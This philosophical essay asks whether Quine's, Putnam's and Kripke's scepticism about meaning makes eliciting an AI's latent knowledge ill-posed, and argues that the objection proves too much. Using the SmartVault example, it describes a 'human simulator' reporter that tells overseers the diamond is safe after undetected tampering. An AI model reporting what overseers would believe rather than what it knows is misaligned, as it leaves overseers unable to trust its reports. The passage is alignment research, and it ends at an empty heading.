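# Does scepticism about meaning prove too much when it is used against eliciting machine knowledge?

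## What is the problem of finding out what a machine knows, and why might it have no right answer?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers, step by step, until its outputs score well on some measure. Whatever the system learns about the world along the way is stored somewhere in those numbers, in a form nobody chose. If such a system becomes better than its overseers at predicting what will happen, they will want honest answers from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example, and treated how to train a system to give such answers as an open technical question.

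The twentieth-century philosophers W. V. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke each set out an argument that seems to show that nothing settles what a speaker means or believes. If they are right, asking what an AI system "really knows" may be like asking for the last digit of pi, which is a grammatical question even though pi has no last digit. A question is ill-posed, in this sense, when it has no unique correct answer.

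### The diamond in the vault

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and moving parts. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robbery, so they give the job to an AI. The core of that AI is the predictor, a model that has learned how the world works. From the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions, it generates a video of what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate some of these videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would rate well.

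The problem is that the ratings are based on the video. Some action sequences produce a reassuring video because the diamond stays where it is, but others produce the same video because a fake has replaced it or something has interfered with the camera. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a clever enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they dislike making people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

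Yet the predictor seems to contain the information about the theft. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond afterwards, it must somehow have taken the tampering into account. This is the main reason for saying that the predictor "knows" about the theft, and the 2021 report keeps that word in quotation marks. The report also treats the facts at issue as ordinary, a view that a sceptic about meaning will want to revisit. People understand what it is for a camera to show, or fail to show, what is happening in a room, and according to the report nothing about this seems "philosophically fraught".

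The proposed remedy is a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions about what the predictor knows. In the simplest design, it is a second output on the same network. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, but outputs an answer instead of a video. If it works, the overseers don't need to understand the plan. They ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no.

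### Two reporters with the same score

To train a reporter, people need questions whose answers they can trust. They have these only for easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will still do so when the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

To see how the hope could fail, suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which arrows show which variables, or nodes, depend on which others, and it gives a probability for every combination of their values. Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks are messier. But they want a method that works whatever the predictor turns out to be like inside, so they think one that breaks down in this simple case has failed.

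The human's net might contain one node for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead contain only a node for each point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator is a reporter that answers by translating the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. Here the translation is easy to spell out. The reporter searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that place, and sets the human's node to match.

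A human simulator, by contrast, is a reporter that answers by working out what a human observer would conclude. It takes only the opening video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and reasons about them as the human would. After a perfect theft, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator answers that it is gone.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to the training questions, because a human observer gets those questions right. Any score that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both. But if the people who label the data make even one mistake, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake.

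Harder questions can expose some faulty reporters but not all. Suppose a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera through a software flaw that an onlooker would miss, and then labels the outcome truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that reasons in human terms more thoroughly than any onlooker could and checks every flaw a human might have thought of. The second reporter still fails when the machine exploits a physical effect missing from the human's picture of the world. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that no training method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is perfect during training.

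These are problems with training, and they don't cast doubt on the idea that one of the two reporters is giving the right answer.

### The assumption that a correct translation exists

That idea looks safe enough for a list of coordinates, but less safe as the machine's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world, moves away from ours. An ontology mismatch is a difference large enough that the concepts in two ontologies do not pair off one to one. The coordinates are a mild case. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that represents the world as atoms while its overseers think in terms of solid objects and fluids, and one that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that do not refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference in level of abstraction, where a human might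 not recognise the machine's categories as abstractions at all.

Mismatch makes the practical problem worse even if a correct translation exists. Penalising complicated reporters is a natural way to favour the direct translator, since a human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translation can keep getting longer, so at some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two and the penalty favours it.

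*Prizes for ELK proposals* is a call for solutions from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the 2021 report. Its working assumption is that both nets reflect some underlying reality and that there is a way to map between them, though the organisation does not know how to do so. On this assumption, a correct translation exists however severe the mismatch, although it may be extremely complex.

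In a footnote to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". They reason that the predictor's net predicts well because it corresponds in some way to reality, and the human's net predicts well for the same reason, so one can go from the machine's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. If f takes the predictor's states to states of the world, and g takes states of the world to settings of the human's nodes, the direct translator computes g(f(s)) for each state s. This account is attractive, but it requires a particular f, and so a fact about which state of the world each internal state stands for. Quine and the others dispute, more or less, whether there is such a fact.

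The paper also suggests that the right answer could be really obvious once found. If aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, it might take years of study to find the true correspondence between the code and everyday objects, but people could then find it obvious. The paper still calls for an account of how they would recognise the right correspondence. A sceptic would add that even if one correspondence is obvious, others might also fit.

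"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proceeds without an answer because it looks for cases in which a training method indisputably fails, and for that it needs only cases where the right answer is clear. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original, a reporter that answers "still here" is wrong. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it is harder to say, and the paper sets the case aside. This is a sensible way to do research, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the clear cases only look clear.

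The same gap shows up in the formal work. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which they keep separate from the true model of the environment. Ask the agent about a variable Y, and let o be what it observes. The answer y is honest if, by the agent's own model,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

An honest answer is the agent's best guess about the variable in question, Y. This definition makes sense only if Y occurs in the agent's model. The paper ensures that it does by assuming that the agent's model and the true one contain the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them in a language that developers and agent share. The paper lists these assumptions among its limitations. Without them it may be difficult even to define ELK, since it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about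 a variable that maps to nothing in its model of the world.

One worry about eliciting machine knowledge is that a human concept might have no counterpart in the machine, whereas sceptics about meaning argue something closer to the reverse, that it might have too many.

### The sceptical charge

A recent target of the charge is Chalmers (2025), who argued in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He pointed out that knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. This does not require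 the system to have a mind, because he uses a generalised sense of propositional attitudes in which even a thermostat plausibly represents one temperature and aims at another.

A thought log would supply much of what a direct translator is supposed to deliver, but *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that there may be no single correct thought log. The abstract starts from interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation assigns to it, where the best interpretation is the one that makes most rational sense of the system's behaviour and inner organisation. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy all these constraints equally well, a difficulty the abstract traces to Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson. The contents of a thought log would then depend on choices the interpreter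 made beforehand.

The charge applies to the vault with little change. A translation manual is a complete scheme that pairs the states of one system with sentences of another's language, and a direct translator has to follow one. If several manuals fit the predictor equally well but yield conflicting reports about the diamond, then "the direct translator" does not pick out any one reporter, and engineers trying to train it have no definite target.

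This is a conditional argument, and the abstract presents it as one. Its conclusion is that we must either reject interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to rule out all but one set of attitudes. Rejecting interpretivism does not answer Putnam and Kripke, whose arguments start from different premises.

The abstract moves quickly between two claims that should be kept separate. One is that the evidence underdetermines what a system believes, and the other is that there may be no unique sequence of beliefs to recover. An overseer with only a camera lacks evidence about whether the diamond is in the vault, but there is still a fact about whether it is there. Indeterminacy is the claim that no fact settles which of several translations is correct, so more evidence wouldn't help. The difference is unusually easy to picture with a machine, because engineers can in principle read every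 number in the predictor and record its whole training. Suppose they have done so, and have also studied everything around it, and two translation manuals still fit. Anyone who thinks the engineers lack only evidence has to name something they have not yet examined.

The diamond whose atoms slowly change is a mild example. Suppose the predictor tracks every atom and the overseers can read everything it tracks. They may still be unable to say whether the original diamond is in the vault, and no further fact about atoms will help them. The sceptic thinks ordinary questions have the same problem.

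It is easy to confuse the claim that the training data do not single out a right answer with the claim that nothing does. A reader commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals* imagined two worlds. In one, people take "Is there a diamond in the room?" to ask about the diamond. In the other, they take it to ask whether they believe there is a diamond. People in both worlds are unable to construct a situation in which the two questions have different answers, so both worlds produce the same training data. The data therefore do not settle what the question means, but in this story the way people in each world understand their own words does. The familiar ELK problem likewise has a right answer that the training data fail to single out, whereas the sceptic needs the much stronger claim that nothing else singles it out either.

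The objection to using scepticism about meaning against eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is that it proves too much. Quine, Putnam and Kripke wrote about human speakers, and if their arguments make it ill-posed to ask what a machine knows, they make it equally ill-posed to ask what a witness saw or what a friend meant. Hardly anyone would give up on testimony and conversation for that reason, so the arguments give no special reason to give up on eliciting what machines know.

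## Do the sceptical arguments about meaning apply to people as well as machines?

The proving-too-much objection works only if the parity claim is true, meaning that the sceptical arguments apply to human communication exactly as they apply to machines. The claim would be false if some step in Quine's argument held only for computers, because a critic could then use the argument against machines without casting doubt on human communication. It would also be false if some step held only for people, but then the argument would not apply to a predictor and the objection would be unnecessary. One way to check is to list each argument's premises and see whether any of them depends on what kind of thing the speaker is.

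### Quine and the rival manuals

Quine imagined a linguist who arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in front of various animals and notes whether he agrees. She also has to guess what counts as a yes (Quine remarks that Turkish gestures are nearly the reverse of English ones). Suppose she succeeds, and whatever prompts the man to assent to "Gavagai" would prompt an English speaker to assent to "There's a rabbit".

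The two sentences now match, but this does not fix what the word "gavagai" refers to. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't settle which of these the word means. The linguist could touch the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to show that the word means the whole animal. But to ask the question, she has to translate the local expression for "is the same as". A rival linguist who translates it as "is part of the same rabbit as" can accept the yes and still believe that "gavagai" means a rabbit part. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this as Quine's reply. Philosophers still disagree about it. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to find better questions for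 the linguist to ask, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that a rival could always adjust.

An overseer of the SmartVault might not care whether the predictor's states stand for diamonds or for undetached diamond parts. A thief who takes one takes the other, so the reporter's yes or no stays the same. But Quine had a further argument, which he meant to apply to the truth of whole sentences. When a prediction fails, people can keep any part of their theory by changing some other part, so quite different theories can fit all the same possible observations. Suppose two translators both believe theory A and agree on how to translate the locals' sentences about rain and rabbits. One attributes theory A to the locals. The other attributes theory B, which neither translator believes but which has the same observable consequences. Quine held that neither translator is wrong.

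Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only the ordinary shortage of evidence, which physicists face too. Quine answered that translation is different. Once physicists have adopted a theory, they take the facts to be as the theory describes them and have no further choice to make. Two translators who have adopted the same theory of nature, and so agree on every physical fact, can still choose different translation manuals.

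Quine's reasoning comes down to this:

1. Either the physical facts settle what a sentence means, or nothing does.
2. The physical facts that bear on meaning are the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour, such as assenting to a sentence in some circumstances and dissenting in others.
3. Rival manuals can fit all those dispositions and still disagree about what the speaker's sentences mean.
4. So no fact settles which manual is correct.

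Physicalism applies to both brains and computer chips, and the claim about rival manuals applies to any language whose sentences go beyond what speakers can observe. The restriction to behaviour is harder to apply to machines. Quine thought a translator has nothing to go on except what people do in observable circumstances. The SmartVault's predictor produces video and has no verbal behaviour, but its engineers can read every number inside it. A sceptic about the network must therefore drop the restriction and claim that rival manuals fit all the facts about its weights, its training and its connections to the camera. This is a much stronger claim, and Quine's rabbit example gives it little support, because two systems with the same outward behaviour may work quite differently inside.

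But the inside of a brain can be examined too, so if an engineer's measurements count as evidence about what a network represents, a neuroscientist's should count as evidence about what a person means. Engineers can examine a network far more easily than anyone can examine a living brain, but that affects only how much evidence people have. The restated premise therefore applies to both people and machines, and it makes scepticism harder to defend in both cases.

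Quine may not have justified his claim about rival manuals. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, concluded that nobody had produced a good argument for or against the thesis. He complained that Quine never specifies exactly what counts as evidence for a manual, which leaves the thesis equally vague. With a network, one could at least specify the evidence. Bostrom also separated large-scale indeterminacy, where rival manuals give a sentence radically different meanings, from small divergences, such as over what counts as a borderline reindeer. An overseer would care a great deal if one manual had "the diamond is safe" where another had "the diamond is gone", but very little if they differed only over borderline cases of a diamond. Bostrom thought the degree of indeterminacy was probably not very high. If he is right, Quine gives little reason to worry about either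 people or predictors.

### From sentences to beliefs

Quine wrote about translating sentences, whereas ELK concerns what a predictor believes or knows. Darmstadter (1974) set out the step from translation to belief in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*. Suppose a speaker sincerely assents to a sentence S, and two equally good manuals translate S as A and as B, where A is true and B is false. If A is a correct translation, then believing S is the same as believing A. By the same reasoning, believing S is the same as believing B. So the belief that A and the belief that B are the same belief, though one is true and the other false. Many people would take this to refute Quine, but he took it to show that something is wrong with the ordinary idea of belief, and he doubted whether it means anything to ask which of the two the speaker really believes.

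Darmstadter treated a belief as a set of brain states. A belief mapping B assigns to each sentence S the set B(S) of brain states that count as believing S. A speaker's assent mechanism is the arrangement in her brain that determines which sentences she says yes to. The mapping describes her if, in general, she assents to S exactly when her brain state is in B(S).

Suppose two speakers of one language, X and Y, have different assent mechanisms, with mapping B₁ describing X and mapping B₂ describing Y. Both assent to S. X's brain state is in B₁(S) but not in B₂(S), and the reverse is true of Y's. Adopting B₁ for the whole language implies that Y does not believe what he says, and adopting B₂ implies the same of X. There seems to be no principled way to choose between the mappings.

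These definitions do not require neurons. The predictor's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, can replace the brain state, and a reporter's yes can count as assent, which makes the reporter an assent mechanism. The sceptic objects that many belief mappings are available for the predictor and that no fact makes one of them right.

Darmstadter expected speakers like X and Y to drift towards a shared assent mechanism, and bilingual speakers towards a shared system of translation, because people predict one another partly by imagination. X notes which sentences Y accepts, imagines accepting them himself, and considers what he would then do. If Y's assents go with different brain states from X's, some of these predictions will fail, and learning more about Y's assents will not always help. Let b be Y's brain state, which is in B₂(S) but not in B₁(S). Even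 when X knows every sentence that Y accepts, he will infer that Y is in a state belonging to B₁ of each of them, which rules out b. Darmstadter admitted that he had made the drift only somewhat probable. One gap in his argument is that different brain states may lead to the same action, in which case X's mistake would go unnoticed.

His reply also relies on a community of people similar enough to predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place, which is not among Quine's premises. An overseer who tries to imagine being the SmartVault's predictor has much less to go on. So the sceptic's premises could fit people and machines equally well and still be easier to answer well for people.

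### Putnam and the shuffled names

*Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) considers an interpretation of English on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, with all the other words reinterpreted so that the same sentences stay true.

Suppose the world contains only a diamond, an egg and a camera. The diamond and the camera are in the vault, the egg is outside it, and the camera films the diamond. A permutation sends each thing to one of the three, possibly itself, and never sends two things to the same one. Let π be the permutation that sends the diamond to the egg, the egg to the camera and the camera to the diamond. We can use π to reinterpret the whole language, so that each name refers to whatever π assigns to its old referent, and each predicate applies to whatever π assigns to the things it used to apply to.

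| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the egg |
| "the egg" | the egg | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is in the vault" | applies to the diamond and the camera | applies to the egg and the diamond |
| "films" | relates the camera to the diamond | relates the diamond to the egg |

"The diamond is in the vault" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It is also true on the shuffled one, where "the diamond" refers to the egg and "is in the vault" applies to the egg. "The egg is in the vault" is false on the ordinary interpretation and also on the shuffled one, where "the egg" refers to the camera and "is in the vault" no longer applies to the camera. "The camera films the diamond" is true on the ordinary interpretation and also on the shuffled one, where "the camera" refers to the diamond,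 "the diamond" refers to the egg, and "films" relates the diamond to the egg.

This works for every sentence. If R is the set of things, or ordered groups of things, that a predicate originally applies to, its shuffled version is

R^π = {(π(a₁), …, π(aₙ)) : (a₁, …, aₙ) is in R}.

Because π never sends two things to the same place, (a₁, …, aₙ) is in R exactly when (π(a₁), …, π(aₙ)) is in R^π. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. So do sentences with "every" and "some", because π leaves nothing out. Three things have 3! = 6 permutations, counting the one that moves nothing, so six schemes of reference agree on every sentence. With ten things, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 such schemes.

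All six schemes give the same yes or no, so an overseer who wants only a correct answer could still ignore the differences between them. But Putnam's argument goes further than shuffling, because it can also make a false report true. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, and the reporter still answers that the diamond is in the vault. If we reinterpret "is in the vault" so that it applies to the diamond and the camera wherever they are, the report becomes true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives the general method. Any consistent theory has a model, a collection of objects and relations of which the theory is true. If the world contains as many things as the model does, one can pair them off and copy the model's relations onto the world, which makes the theory true of the world whatever the world is like.

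Putnam required an acceptable interpretation to fit what people observe as well as the theory they hold, and he showed that many interpretations still meet both requirements. If the only observational requirement is that the theory predict people's sensations correctly, even everyday words such as "cat" and "dog" can refer to different things on different acceptable interpretations. The SmartVault's predictor is close to this case, because its engineers train it only to predict the video correctly.

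The argument has these premises:

1. Only the sentences a speaker accepts, and the observations those sentences must match, could fix what the speaker's words refer to.
2. Many different assignments of things to words satisfy both requirements.
3. The speaker has no non-natural mental power that attaches words to things.
4. So nothing fixes what the speaker's words refer to.

Many assignments fit as a matter of logic, whoever uses the language. Someone might still claim that people have a special power to grasp what their words stand for and that computers lack it. Putnam considered appeals to such a power unhelpful and almost certainly bad science. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis doubted that the power would even solve the problem. He asked why grasping a cat with "noetic rays" should be a better way for people to refer to her than holding her in their hands.

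Putnam used a machine to make his case about people. Cognitive psychologists at the time modelled the brain as a computer with an internal language, "mentalese". A program for using that language deals only with what is inside the computer, so Putnam wondered how its terms could stand for anything outside. He concluded that if people think in mentalese, none of their concepts applies to a definite range of things. A critic of ELK can hardly use this argument against machines without also applying it to people.

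The sceptical argument may apply even to a predictor with no internal language, as van der Gaast argued in *A Defense of Russellian Descriptivism* (2014). He imagines a careful psychology that infers people's beliefs from their surroundings and behaviour. On his view, it would describe a person's total belief in roughly the form "there are some things related to one another in such and such ways". Putnam's recipe then shows that almost any world contains things related in those ways, under some choice of relations, so the belief could hardly be false. On this reading, the argument concerns how any state can be about anything, which someone building a reporter needs to know.

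### "Just more theory"

Putnam argued that citing causes does not settle what words refer to, because it adds just more theory. A natural causal answer is that English speakers use "diamond" for diamonds because diamonds, and not eggs, have regularly prompted them to say it. This answer consists of further sentences, for example that a word refers to whatever regularly causes people to use it. A permutation can reassign what "causes" and all the other words refer to, and the new sentences will keep their truth values, as the sentences about the vault did. Citing causes would help only if something had already attached "causes" to one particular relation "with metaphysical glue".

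Lewis thought that Putnam had confused a constraint with a description of it. If a causal theory of reference is correct, an acceptable interpretation must assign each word something actually causally connected to its use, not just make the sentences of the causal theory true. The shuffled interpretation in the table gives every sentence the right truth value, but it still fails because no suitable causal chain runs from the egg to people's use of "the diamond". A sceptic can keep asking what the words of this answer refer to, and he will never lose an argument on those terms. Lewis replied that the answer may still be correct, and that its words may refer to the right things because of the constraint it describes.

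I find no such disagreement between people and machines over causation itself.

A causal chain can run from a diamond to a person through an eye and a nerve, or to a network through a lens and a cable. The network doesn't need a theory of causation for this chain to exist. It is harder to say which chains matter, since a fake diamond can also cause a video that appears to show a real one, but people have the same problem because they can mistake fakes for diamonds too.

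Lewis preferred a constraint on the things referred to. Collections differ in how much objective similarity their members share. Silver things are more alike than metal things, green things are less alike than either, and "grue" things (green up to some future date and blue afterwards) are less alike still. The more alike the members, the more natural the collection and the better it is as a referent. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes this as a requirement in addition to fitting the data. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making the speaker's theory true and assigning natural referents.

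In the three-object example, the shuffled predicates do badly by this standard, though the shuffled names do not, because an egg is as respectable an object as a diamond. The things in the vault share a location, but only π groups the egg with the diamond. The interpretation that made the false report come out true also does badly, since it counts a stolen diamond as "in the vault" wherever the thief takes it.

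Naturalness is a weaker reply to Quine's argument. In a note, Lewis conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. Van der Gaast objected to the whole approach because it implies that people could be wrong about the external world in ways they could never correct. He suggested anchoring thought in experience instead.

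These two proposals have different implications for whether the sceptical arguments apply equally to people and machines. Naturalness belongs to the referents, so it favours the same interpretations whether the speaker is a person or a network. If only experience can anchor thought, it matters a great deal whether a network has any, because people might have an answer to Putnam that machines lack.

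### Kripke and the new sum

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke presented a puzzle about what a person meant in the past. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives a short version. Someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

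x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Neither 68 nor 57 is less than 57, so 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. He wants to know what makes it the case that she meant plus, and so why she ought to answer 125 if she is to go on using the word as she did before. His argument runs as follows:

1. If a speaker means plus by "plus", some fact makes this so, and it determines how she ought to answer new sums.
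2. Every ordinary fact about her either fits a deviant rule as well as it fits addition, or shows only what she does and not what she ought to do.
3. An extra fact of meaning, over and above the ordinary ones, would be mysterious.
4. So no fact makes it the case that she means plus.

Most of the sceptic's argument rules out the ordinary facts that might settle what she meant. Her past use doesn't settle it, because plus and quus give the same answer to every sum she has done. Kripke writes, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples instantiating this function." She may also have given herself a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps. If she cites another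 rule to explain this one, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way.

A speaker may have a mental image whenever she uses a word, but the image does not determine how to apply the word to a new case either. An image of a green patch could equally guide someone who means green or someone who means grue.

Her dispositions to answer look more promising, because they cover sums she has never done. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three objections to relying on dispositions. A person's dispositions are finite, because people die and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. Her dispositions therefore also fit a function that gives the sum for numbers she could handle in her lifetime and 5 for the rest. We could try to describe how she would answer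 with a bigger brain and a longer life, but nobody knows what such a person would do. Saying that she would carry out her intention to add assumes that she meant addition, which is the point in dispute.

People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, and 11 to 6 + 6. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. The underlying objection, which Kripke considered the most important, is that a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, whereas what she means is supposed to determine what she ought to say.

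One could still insist that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that cannot be explained in other terms. Kripke granted that this position might in a sense be irrefutable, but he called it desperate. On this view, a finite mind would have to contain something that covers infinitely many sums, and the person would have to know about it directly.

Kripke's argument needs less modification than Quine's when the speaker is a network, because Kripke puts "no behaviorist limitations" on the facts that an opponent may cite. Engineers may therefore cite every weight and activation. The facts Kripke considers include the workings of machines such as calculators, because someone might hope that a machine could embody her intention to add. But a calculator also handles only finitely many sums, and nobody can call one of its answers a malfunction without assuming what it was supposed to compute.

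The appeal to a speaker's own past does need restating for a network, because Kripke's sceptic addresses someone who is trying to justify her present answer by what she meant before. A network's past consists of its training examples and the changes they made to its weights. Suppose engineers train a network on sums of numbers below 57, and it then outputs 125 for 68 + 57. They can work out from the weights what it will output for every sum it can take as input. If it outputs 10 for 6 + 5, they can call that a mistake because they wanted it to add. But they are then relying on their own intentions, and the sceptic will ask what fact makes it true that they meant addition.

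A defender of ELK could object that a network does not try to follow rules, so its own standards do not determine what it ought to say. That may be true, but then Kripke's first premise does not apply to the network, and his argument gives no reason to think that its states lack definite content. A critic who uses the argument against machines has to grant that a network can get something right or wrong in the relevant sense, and the network then faces the same difficulty as a person.

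An engineer who understood the network well enough could tell whether training had produced the direct translator or the human simulator, so the two are not a case of Kripke's problem, though they resemble plus and quus. Kripke's sceptic would accept this and then ask what makes the predictor's internal state represent that the diamond is in the vault, rather than some deviant condition that coincides with it in every case the predictor could ever process.

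### What a critic of machines would have to add

None of the premises is about machines. Quine's restriction to behaviour and Kripke's appeal to a speaker's own past were both meant for people. Each has to be reworded to fit a network, but the reworded versions still apply to people. So, as far as their premises go, the sceptical arguments apply equally to people and machines.

A critic who dismisses questions about machine knowledge but still trusts human testimony therefore needs a further premise about how people and machines differ. He might say that people share a way of life in which they constantly predict one another, or that experience fixes what their thoughts are about. Either difference could matter a great deal. But the critic would have to show that networks lack the feature in question and that nothing else can play the same role, and the gavagai, permutation and quus arguments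 would not help him show this.

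## How does the proving-too-much objection work?

If the sceptical arguments have no premise about machines in particular, a defender of ELK can turn them back on the critic in three lines:

1. If the arguments of Quine, Putnam and Kripke show that translating a machine's states is ill-posed, they also show that translating what people say is ill-posed.
2. Translating what people say is not ill-posed.
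3. So these arguments do not show that translating a machine's states is ill-posed.

The argument is valid. Nobody can show that a false claim is true, so premise 2 implies that the sceptics have not shown human translation to be ill-posed. By premise 1, if they had shown that translating a machine's states is ill-posed, they would also have shown that human translation is. So they have not shown it about machines, though translating a machine's states might still be ill-posed for some other reason.

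### What the premises need

Premise 1 is a little weaker than the parity claim, because it can still be true if the sceptical arguments work better against people than against machines. Quine's restriction to behaviour may be an example. Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA* quotes him as saying that a psychologist may choose whether to be a behaviourist, but "in linguistics one has no choice", because people learn language by observing what others say and having their own attempts corrected. Nobody learns the predictor's internal code that way, so Quine has less reason to ignore what happens inside a network than inside a person. This difference is consistent with premise 1, but the premise could be false if some fact fixes what people mean and machines have nothing like it.

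Premise 2 requires only that the acceptable translation manuals agree on the answers people rely on. Suppose each manual m attributes to a speaker an answer m(q) to a question q. The question is ill-posed for that speaker if two acceptable manuals give conflicting answers, so that m₁(q) ≠ m₂(q), and no fact favours either manual. As with the reporter, translating "diamond" as "undetached diamond parts" creates no such conflict. If a witness says that the diamond is gone, her answer to whether it is still there is "no" under either translation, so the question has a unique answer even though her language has no unique translation.

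Lewis accepted some harmless indeterminacy. He cited the philosopher Hartry Field's example of the word "mass" in Newton's physics, which has two possible referents that fit about equally well and none that fits better. He thought nobody should deny that such cases exist, because the rival interpretations have much in common. Under the objection, the same standard has to apply to people and machines, so a critic can't call a question to a machine ill-posed merely because several translation manuals fit.

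### Rejecting a conclusion before finding the fault

Lewis accepted something like premise 2 because he thought we know in advance that Putnam's argument goes wrong somewhere, and "the challenge is to find out where". He compared it to a proof that there are no people, presented by a man who concludes that he himself does not exist. Lewis's response is reasonable for anyone who is surer that people can talk about cats than that only accepted sentences and observations could fix what "cat" refers to, as most people are. A philosopher who is surer of Putnam's premises will accept his conclusion instead.

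The objection to Quine often appeals to the success of translators. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, objected that people do translate foreign languages, which "ought not to be possible under Quinean strictures". But as Bostrom explained, Quine did not hold that it is hard to find out what foreign sentences mean. Each of the rival translation manuals works on its own, and they cause trouble only when a translator switches between them. Translators who keep to one manual would succeed just as well if Quine were right, so their success is not evidence against him.

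McGinn also had a better argument, which appeals to the uniformity of nature. A mad scientist might be manipulating a speaker's brain so that her word "rabbit" switches between meaning rabbit and meaning undetached rabbit part, with no change in what she says. Electrons and protons might keep swapping charges without any observable effect. Nobody takes these possibilities seriously, because we assume that nature is uniform unless we have evidence otherwise. McGinn thought we may assume the same of different speakers. The man who says "Gavagai" has needs, senses and a way of life like ours, so it would be bizarre for him to mean undetached rabbit parts.

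This is a good reason to prefer "rabbit" if there is a fact about what the man means and the evidence leaves it open. But Quine denied that there is such a fact. He thought the two manuals did not describe different states of nature, and if so, the uniformity of nature can't help anyone choose between them. In another essay, *Indeterminacy*, McGinn recommended treating the problem as one of ignorance, where the man's meaning is definite but we can't look into his mind. This is an alternative to Quine's view, but someone who accepts Quine's premises will want to know which of them is false.

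The appeal to uniformity also depends on the speaker being human, and a predictor does not have our needs or senses. If premise 2 holds only because people are so alike, the sceptical arguments could fail against people but succeed against machines, in which case premise 1 would be false.

An informal version of the objection came up on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment. *Yet another way to think about the alignment problem* originally had a paragraph on the indeterminacy of translation. A reader did not see how the indeterminacy led to the next step, since it seemed to have no effect on anyone's outward behaviour. The author replied that nobody can prove or disprove it, for the same reason that nobody can do so for solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. In the author's view, it showed at most that people could never be 100% certain that a system was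 safe, which was already obvious, so the author deleted the paragraph.

The comparison is not exact. Solipsism is true or false whether or not anyone can tell, whereas Quine thought there was no fact about which of the rival translations was right. But the comparison works well enough as a point about consistency. People who don't let solipsism stop them from talking to their friends need some further reason to let Quine's argument stop them from questioning a machine.

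### Three strengths of the objection

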